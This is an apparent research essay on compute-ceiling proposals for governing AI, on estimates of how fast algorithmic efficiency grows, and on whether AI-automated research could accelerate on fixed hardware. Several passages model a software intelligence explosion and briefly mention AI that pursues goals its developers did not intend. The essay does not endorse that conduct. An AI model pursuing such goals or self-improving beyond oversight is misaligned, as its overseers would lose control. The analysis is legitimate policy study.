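Scher and colleagues illustrate how quickly better algorithms could undermine a ceiling by citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over six years of progress would make up the thousandfold difference between their ceiling and Aguirre's.

They would therefore restrict research as well, though they acknowledge that this is "normally a bad idea". Their treaty covers research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored clusters, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The coalition would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved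 list.

They worry in part that progress can be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or around two years of ordinary progress. A regulator might get no warning of the next such invention.

Scher and colleagues think a ban on research is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But Barnett points out that such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors wouldn't learn much from interviewing human researchers if AI systems did most of the work.

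Aguirre would instead let an international agency lower the ceiling as algorithms improve, and also forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold, using tests to show when a model reaches a known level of ability with less compute than before. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, Miotti and colleagues would require developers to get a license for any modification that makes an existing model more capable.

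Lowering the ceiling works only if regulators learn of better methods in time. An expert panel without access to Anthropic would probably have overestimated the company's compute, as other outsiders did, and left the ceiling too high.

### Runs, speed and research compute

A ceiling can apply to a single training run, to the speed of a system or cluster, or to all the compute a developer uses for research.

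A ceiling on training runs limits the size of each one, but not how many a company carries out. With 10^20 FLOP/s of hardware, a company could fit more than 3,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP into a year. Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors would have to approve each run, but the ceiling itself would permit them all. This matters because researchers find better methods largely by comparing many smaller runs.

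A ceiling on computing speed restricts how many operations can be done per second. If it applies to training, the largest runs take longer. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes more than three years. Aguirre applies the limit to models in use, to keep them from operating too quickly. The limit doesn't restrict how much hardware a company owns or how many separate systems it runs.

A cap on research compute covers all the compute a developer uses to make better models, including training runs, experiments, and the agents that write the code and design the experiments. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, argued for this kind of cap in November 2026. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) had criticized Pachocki's plan to base limits partly on pretraining loss, and Stein-Perlman replied that it was crucial to limit AI research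 itself. If a rule restricts only training runs or the capabilities of the resulting models, he argued, companies will keep accumulating better algorithms, China might steal them, and the slowdown will probably end suddenly. His second choice was to delay the deployment of new models.

### A million researchers under the ceiling

Take a company whose hardware performs 10^20 FLOP/s at full use. If it trains a model right up to a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the run takes

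10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

When the run ends, the company can use the same hardware to run copies of the model as AI researchers. Suppose the model uses 10^11 parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a token costs 2 × 10^11 FLOP. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second, far faster than anyone types, needs

(2 × 10^11) × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

Chips that generate text often run well below their rated speed, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. At 10% use, the company gets 10^19 FLOP/s out of its hardware, which is enough for

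10^19 ÷ 10^13 = 10^6 copies

That is a million AI researchers, more than thirty times the number of agents Anthropic had at work in August 2026. They would get less done than a million human researchers, because they would tend to make the same mistakes as each other and their experiments would also need compute, leaving less for running the copies.

A ceiling on training runs does not affect copies of an already trained model, since Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters. The copies can spend all their time looking for ways to get a more capable model out of the next permitted run.

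Scher and colleagues wrote that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. As of August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough to make this necessary. That assessment is probably out of date, given what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported since.

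Aguirre's rules come closer to covering the million researchers. The speed limit wouldn't stop them, since together they perform 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of what it allows. But Aguirre's definition of training compute includes any earlier computation that could have changed the result, even if another AI model performed it, back to the last point where a person made a significant change. Read literally, that includes research done by AIs on the training method. Even so, the million copies would need about three years to use up 10^27 FLOP, and any significant change by a person during that time would restart the count.

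### Caps on research compute

A direct cap avoids these questions of definition because it limits the copies and their experiments together. An essay by the blogger felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), proposes a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for research and development. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax at a rate that rose with their use. A ceiling on individual runs would remain as a backstop against evasion. The cap is for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and the tax is for harms that grow more gradually.

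felipecalerof would rather have caps that rise over time, at a rate regulators can change, than a complete pause. Nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that comes too early also stops people from learning when that will be, and it may not leave any more time later on.

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes instead regulating how companies divide their compute. For example, a company might have to devote at least 70% to running models for outside customers and 25% to safety research. The remaining 5% would cover everything else, including training new models, running experiments and running AI systems that do research. For comparison, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research compute to safety in July 2026, and research compute is only part of its total.

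Companies would have an incentive to label ordinary research as safety research, so AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. Any improvement in capabilities would then also help their competitors. Auditors with extensive access would check the 70% share reserved for customers. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Otherwise, an outside firm could use the customer share for research and sell the results back to them.

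In the example above, 5% of the hardware would run 50,000 copies instead of a million, and fewer if any of it were used for experiments. Fifty thousand is still more agents than Anthropic had at work in August, but the limit would be a real constraint.

A limit set as a share grows with the company's hardware. If the company builds three times as much, its 5% triples as well. The bill that Bonta and Becker introduced in California has the same weakness because it would also limit a share. Another drawback, according to AI Futures Project, is that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to slow down later, when the risks are greater and AI could help more with safety research.

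A cap on research compute also requires someone to distinguish research from a company's other work. The same model on the same chips might write software for a customer and, later that day, training code for its developer. A ceiling on training runs is easier to verify in this respect, which may be why the treaty proposals started with one.

The think tank IFP would make restrictions conditional. It proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources to less risky uses, such as running models for customers and developing new applications.

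### Lost benefits, concentrated power and states that stay out

The most obvious drawback of a ceiling is losing whatever better models would have achieved. IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among these benefits. Aguirre replies that people have barely begun to use the models they already have, and that specialized systems can provide much of what those models can't. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would also allow exceptions to their ceiling for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

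Aguirre concedes that delaying some cures would be a real drawback, but argues that waiting is much safer than rushing. People could still build superintelligence later, once they knew how to do it safely, and almost everyone would still benefit. That is a strong argument for a delay of a few years, but Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. The benefits would then come too late for many people now alive.

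*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which argues for restraint, acknowledges that international limits tend to concentrate power and centralize AI development. The MIRI treaty would do so openly, by letting either the United States or China veto any training run above 10^22 FLOP anywhere in the coalition. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, since a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This reply is less convincing if one expects superintelligence to be far off, because the treaty would then concentrate power well before the danger was close.

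Aguirre's version is less intrusive. Regulators could collect only data on how much computation the hardware performs, without seeing the models or their training data, and only a few large companies would have to comply. Aguirre admits that this looks a lot like nationalizing computing power, but considers it far safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. AI Futures Project adds that a government can't easily use a rule on compute to punish a company it dislikes if the same percentages apply to everyone.

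The hardest problem is a country that refuses to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. This is more feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the lithography machines they require. Members would sanction countries that kept trying to build superintelligence, then disrupt the work by whatever other means they chose. But the plan needs both the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it.

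In support of domestic limits, the felipecalerof essay suggests that the American lead might grow large enough for the United States to slow down alone. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. That argument is stronger for a cap on research compute than for a ceiling on training runs. Under a ceiling on runs, American companies would keep finding better algorithms, and a country outside the agreement could steal them and use them in training runs as large as its hardware allowed.

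## How algorithmic efficiency weakens a fixed compute limit

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even if every country obeys it. A limit loses most of its force within a year on some estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and in about five years on others.

### Effective compute and how long a limit lasts

Effective compute is physical compute adjusted for how well the developer uses it:

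E = C × A(t)

C is training compute in FLOP, and A(t) is algorithmic efficiency in year t relative to a base year, when A equals 1. If a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to match a model that would have taken 10^25 with the base year's methods, A has risen to 10. A also rises when developers find better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

Suppose A grows by a factor g each year, so that A(t) = g^t. A capability that needs a given amount of effective compute then needs less and less physical compute:

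C(t) = E ÷ g^t

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP in the base year will need only 10^25 once g^t = 10. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

If g is 3, this takes 2.1 years. If g is 10, it takes one year, and if g is 60, about seven months.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), then three years after the United States set its first threshold in October 2023, a developer could match a 10^26-FLOP model from 2023 with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. If efficiency grows tenfold each year (g = 10), 10^23 FLOP would be enough. This makes it less surprising that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the US threshold.

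A ceiling meant to hold capability constant has to fall as A rises. If E_max is the most effective compute a government wants to allow, the most physical compute it can permit in year t is

C_max(t) = E_max ÷ g^t

so the ceiling must shrink by the factor g every year. With g at 10, the MIRI treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would drop to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two. By then it would have reached the level below which the treaty lets anyone train without permission.

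No existing law has a threshold that falls on a schedule. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU AI Act allows its threshold to be updated but has no formula for doing so automatically. Some scholars have recommended raising that threshold instead, to 10^26 FLOP.

A ceiling that nobody lowered would still slow progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Without a ceiling, effective compute would therefore grow by a factor of 4.1 × g each year, and for developers already at the ceiling it would grow by g alone. Capabilities tend to track the logarithm of effective compute, and on that scale the ceiling removes 56% of the growth if g is 3, but only 26% if g is 60. (This assumes that the ceiling leaves g itself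 unchanged, which may be wrong.)

### Estimates from existing models

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they measure compute and capability and attribute to A whatever improvement the compute doesn't explain. Any error in those measurements ends up in the estimate of g. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting the inputs.

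Most of the later debate starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank, and fitted a scaling law that allowed for improvement over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8, usually rounded to 3. This estimate is very imprecise. In the published version, the 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which puts g between 1.5 and 64. The estimate also covers only pretraining, and the data end before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

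Aaron Scher of MIRI got much higher numbers from newer models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025) combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope gives g for that score. The median was 16 and a weighted average was about 60. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guessed 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

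For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold saving in that time corresponds to a g of about 40.

The slopes for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, and a critic replying to Scher took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The median still seems the safer number. The method uses the model trained with the least compute at each score, so if Epoch AI has underestimated the compute of a single model, g comes out too high. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. And because Scher used each reasoning model's score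 at its highest effort, some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute at inference.

Scher notes that this is a rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it. Progress at the frontier, where better methods let the leading developers go further on a fixed amount of compute, may be slower. A developer catching up knows that the capability is achievable and can train on text written by the model that reached it first.

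Which rate applies depends on the rule. The catch-up rate is right for a trigger threshold, which lets the frontier advance and has to cover models that imitate it with less compute. For a ceiling, the catch-up rate is probably too high, because if nobody may train a more capable model, developers have to find each new capability without one to learn from. But the MIRI treaty would let companies keep running models they had already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so the catch-up rate could still apply until new models under the ceiling had caught up with those.

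Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess for g is now 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting all training compute including post-training. Most of the studies Ho collected either fit a statistical model or draw lines through a handful of AI models. The choice of method affects the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, gives about 6 by its main method and 20 by an alternative.

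Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks stop being useful once models score close to full marks. The 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could change the result a great deal, possibly making the estimated progress nine times slower. There is hardly any public data on post-training. Anthropic once gave a figure of 3 for it but didn't explain how it got that number.

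Ho also doubts the figure of 10. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a g of 10 implies that efficiency improved about a millionfold between them, although their designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the improvement came from better data, including text written by stronger models. In distillation, for instance, DistilBERT kept 97% of its larger teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used on the teacher. A rule that counted that compute, as Aguirre's ceiling would, should weaken more slowly.

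### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the old methods directly by removing one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They also overlapped, so their combined gain was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Even with generous estimates for untested improvements, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

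To look for the rest, they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture for language models, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352. A second change, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, also helps more at larger scales and contributes another factor of 3.7. With everything else included, the total gain is a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes account for 88% of the total.

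This means A depends on C as well as on time. The transformer was a modest improvement for someone training a tiny model in 2017 and an enormous one for someone training a large model in 2023, even though nobody had to invent anything in between. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough compute to use them. Some of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was a few inventions whose benefits grew with the size of training runs.

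The evidence for this is only suggestive. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extrapolates the trend across about five orders of magnitude. Ho, discussing an earlier version, called this extrapolation heroic. Ho also notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

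Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a different experiment at small scale. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year. When they measured the two separately, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 over the whole period and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han expect their yearly figure to understate progress at the frontier, partly because some improvements help only in large models.

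| Estimate | Basis | g | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 compute, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho | Review of the literature, all training | 10 | 1 year |
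| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | about 60 | 7 months |

Small developers get less out of new algorithms than the usual estimates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would deliver in ten years. A small company or a terrorist group that trains a model from scratch is therefore further behind than a g of 3 or 10 implies. Distillation or downloading someone else's model narrows the gap.

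The finding is good news for a ceiling that keeps everyone at small scale. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the think tank Forethought uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing, but only about every 13 months for a developer stuck at 10^18 FLOP. At that slower rate, a tenfold saving would take 3.6 years instead of 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues have since lowered their estimate for the growing runs. Forethought concludes that a hard ceiling on training runs would work better than people had thought, and that the case for also restricting research, as the MIRI treaty would, is weaker.

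Forethought thinks it would be hard to hold back algorithms while allowing training runs to keep growing, because large runs make good algorithms obvious. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer easily beats an LSTM.

I would not rely on the good news too heavily, though it does point in a useful direction.

The proposed ceilings leave room for large efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain at about 10^22 FLOP, far below ceilings of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. Better data would also keep helping under a low ceiling, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste. Nobody has good measurements for reinforcement learning, but Forethought expects its gains to depend on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success.

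### More developers, and more capable leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach higher performance than before.

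In their model, a developer invests i dollars. The function f_h converts the money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so the cost of a capability falls faster than it would with better algorithms alone. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

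If a dangerous capability appears at a certain level of performance, the largest developer will reach it first, a mid-sized company later, and eventually an individual. By then the largest developer will have built something more powerful. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest developers for early warning and use the time before the capability spreads to prepare defenses.

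A trigger threshold deals mainly with the performance effect. It lets a government monitor the leading developers as long as they stay above it. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, adjusts automatically as the leaders scale up, but it misses developers who later reach the same capabilities with less compute. Lowering an absolute threshold would cover those developers, but it would also cover a growing number of small ones.

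A ceiling on training runs stops leading developers from adding compute, but they can still improve their models by using better methods at the ceiling. It does little about the access effect below the ceiling, where cheaper chips and better algorithms let other developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers will use their better models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do, but a ceiling would shrink that advantage. Controls on who can buy chips act on the access effect directly, though they have to reach smaller and smaller clusters as efficiency improves. Of these measures, only restrictions on research slow the efficiency gains that drive both the leaders' progress at the ceiling and the access effect.

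### Whether compute limits eventually stop working

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that if algorithms keep improving, governing AI through compute will probably become infeasible eventually. Governments can keep lowering the ceiling for the data centers they monitor, but dangerous training runs will eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor, and in the end perhaps on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett considers this almost impossible to reverse because nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm.

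The formula gives a rough estimate of the timing. One A100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. For that to equal a 10^24-FLOP run today, A has to rise 250-fold, which takes five years if g is 3 and about two and a half if g is 10. If the danger begins at Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP instead, it takes about 11 years if g is 3 and five and a half if g is 10. These are probably underestimates, because small-scale training, such as a run on a single chip, gains least from new algorithms. Even so, a fixed ceiling would very likely stop being effective before the end of a halt that lasted decades, as Scher and colleagues think theirs might have to. They also expect models trained at their ceiling to become more capable, "potentially much more", even before the treaty takes effect.

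An extended pause has the same problem. Pilz and colleagues think that developers could coordinate a pause while only a few of them have access to a dangerous capability, but that the access effect would gradually give others access too. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

However, a compute ceiling may also limit the experiments that produce these gains. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so a researcher with little compute would discard them. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. In that case, g would fall once the ceiling took effect, and estimates from years of rapidly growing compute would overstate how quickly the ceiling becomes less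 effective.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) finds that half of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But this count doesn't weigh innovations by importance. Much would depend on which half remained possible, because Gundlach and colleagues found that a couple of changes can matter more than all the others together.

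The idea that a limit leaves too little compute for experiments applies better to a cap on total research compute than to a ceiling on individual runs, because a ceiling rules out only the experiments that need a very large run.

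## Whether a compute limit slows AI research done by AI

Published estimates of g mostly describe years when people did nearly all the research. When AI does the research, a gain in efficiency also adds research capacity, because the same chips can run more copies of a model or a better model. A company might then keep speeding up its research without buying more hardware, in which case a compute limit would not hold it back for long.

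### The loop on fixed hardware

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this kind of process:

dA/dt = k A^(1−b) R^m

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research input, the useful effort going into better algorithms. The constant k only sets the units. The exponent m describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if m is 1, and less than doubles it if m is below 1, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

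Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = k R^m ÷ A^b

If R stays constant, growth slows as A rises. AI companies have so far avoided this by adding researchers and chips every year.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and let R rise in proportion to A, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. Putting A in place of R gives

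growth rate = k A^(m−b)

If m is greater than b, growth accelerates, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. If m is smaller than b, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress slows after an initial boost from automation. Researchers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, or a software-only singularity, because it needs no new hardware.

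The answer depends on the ratio m/b. In the long run, this ratio equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, so researchers can try to estimate it from history. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated that it was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Earlier estimates for other kinds of software, by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, were a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision.

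A median of 1.2 makes acceleration somewhat more likely than not, but it is a weak basis for policy. The ratio m/b can't be more certain than g, and estimates of g run from under 2 to about 60. For the same growth in research input, a g of 10 implies a ratio twice as high as a g of 3, which is easily enough to move it from below 1 to above 1.

Assuming that research input rises exactly in step with efficiency is also a simplification. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. It increases the AI research that each unit of compute yields, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in this model are complements, meaning that too little work on one limits the value of work on the others. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for people to do whatever the AI can't, so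 progress on those tasks could matter more than adding another million AI researchers.

### When experiments run short

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and most tests mean training or running a model. Research input therefore combines two things: research labour L, which can come from people or AI, and experiment compute K. A common way to combine them with equal weights is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

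The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. Labour and experiments are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Start with L = K = 1, which makes R equal to 1, and then raise labour a hundredfold while experiment compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

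R = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K) = 2 ÷ (0.01 + 1) = 1.98

No amount of labour can raise R above 2, because adding labour does not shrink the 1/K term. The researchers have more ideas than they can test, so any new ideas only add to the number waiting to be tested.

With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and

R = (½√L + ½√K)² = (5 + 0.5)² ≈ 30

Here the researchers can make a lot of progress through theory and careful choice of experiments. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(LK) and R rises to 10. If experiment compute also rose a hundredfold, R would be 100 at every elasticity.

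Putting this back into the growth equation shows how a cap affects growth over time. The table gives the growth rate after a hundredfold rise in efficiency, as a multiple of the starting rate, assuming that m is 1 and that labour rises in proportion to efficiency.

| Experiment compute and elasticity | m/b = 1.2 | m/b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, elasticity 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Fixed, elasticity 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
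| Fixed, elasticity 2 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Rises in step with labour | 2.2 | 10 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a cap on compute stops the loop. Efficiency still improves, but ever more slowly, and making the AI researchers better barely helps. With an elasticity of 2, the cap only slows the loop, although the delay can be long if m/b is barely above 1. When m/b is 1.2, efficiency growth first falls by nearly 40% and returns to its starting rate only after efficiency has risen more than 3,000-fold.

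At an elasticity of 1, the intermediate case, growth accelerates under a cap only if m multiplied by labour's share of research input exceeds b. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets that share at 0.7, because labour makes up around 70% of American spending on research and development. The ratio m/b would then have to be above 1.4. With the equal weights used in the example, it would have to be above 2.

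A company can ease a shortage of experiments by moving chips from its agents to experiments. Suppose it splits its research compute equally between the two, and its agents then become a hundred times more productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, the best split gives the agents only about 9% of the chips, and R reaches 3.3 instead of the 1.98 it would reach with the original split. Moving chips raises the limit on R but doesn't remove it, because R still can't exceed 4 however productive the agents become.

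*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds two possible bottlenecks: compute for running the agents and compute for training the final model. Unlike the others, a shortage of training compute limits what the company can build with its discoveries rather than how many it makes.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

The main attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the mix of compute and staff responded to their relative cost. If companies switch heavily to whichever input gets cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes.

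In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so AI research done by AI could plausibly accelerate on fixed hardware. In their alternative model, the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0. Research input then equals whichever is scarcer, so extra AI researchers add nothing once compute for experiments is the scarcer input.

The two models differ in how they measure the number of experiments. The baseline uses the amount of research compute, while the alternative also adjusts for the increasing compute needed for experiments near the frontier. If a company's research compute grows tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments under the baseline. But if its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before under the alternative.

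The right count depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Evidence from elsewhere is split. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements gained most of their value at large scale, which favors the alternative model. Barnett found that half of a set of innovations needed little compute, which favors the baseline. Anthropic's agents reached a weak-supervision result with little compute, but it did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, as one would expect if small experiments are useful only up to a point.

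Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak, particularly on research compute and wages. The sample is also small, covering four companies over a decade in which they had far less AI labour than is available today. A better test would give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate the elasticity.

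Davidson thinks skeptics overstate the bottleneck. Faster and more capable researchers could choose tests more carefully, run them on smaller models, catch bugs before wasting a run, and stop failing runs early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train an experimental model to a given level, so the same chips can test more ideas. This would raise K in the formula.

The last of these arguments works only if researchers can keep running experiments on models of a given capability. If each new idea has to be tested on something close to the best current model, the compute saved goes into making the test models better, and the number of tests doesn't rise. Davidson's other arguments are harder to dismiss, but they have limits too. For example, choosing experiments perfectly could avoid every failed run, but it wouldn't reduce the compute needed for the successful ones.

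Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical of the loop. Erdil has argued that research effort and compute grew together, so past progress can't show that effort alone would have been enough. On November 27, Patel (2026) published a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In it, Erdil defined the software-only singularity as a loop running on a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. The loop would have to continue "for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out", giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, arguing that the evidence isn't strong enough to support a higher estimate.

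Kokotajlo puts the probability at over 50%. He gives slightly better than even odds that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. Once it does, he expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. That would remove the data constraint in Erdil's definition, but not necessarily a shortage of compute for experiments.

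A cap on research compute would be effective if Erdil is right about bottlenecks, but it would also be less necessary. If Kokotajlo is right, the need is urgent, though a cap on compute alone may not be enough. The case for a cap is strongest between these two views, where AI labour has become abundant but companies need more chips to take advantage of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another kind of evidence is one company's actual rate of progress. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, until October 29, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR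 took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

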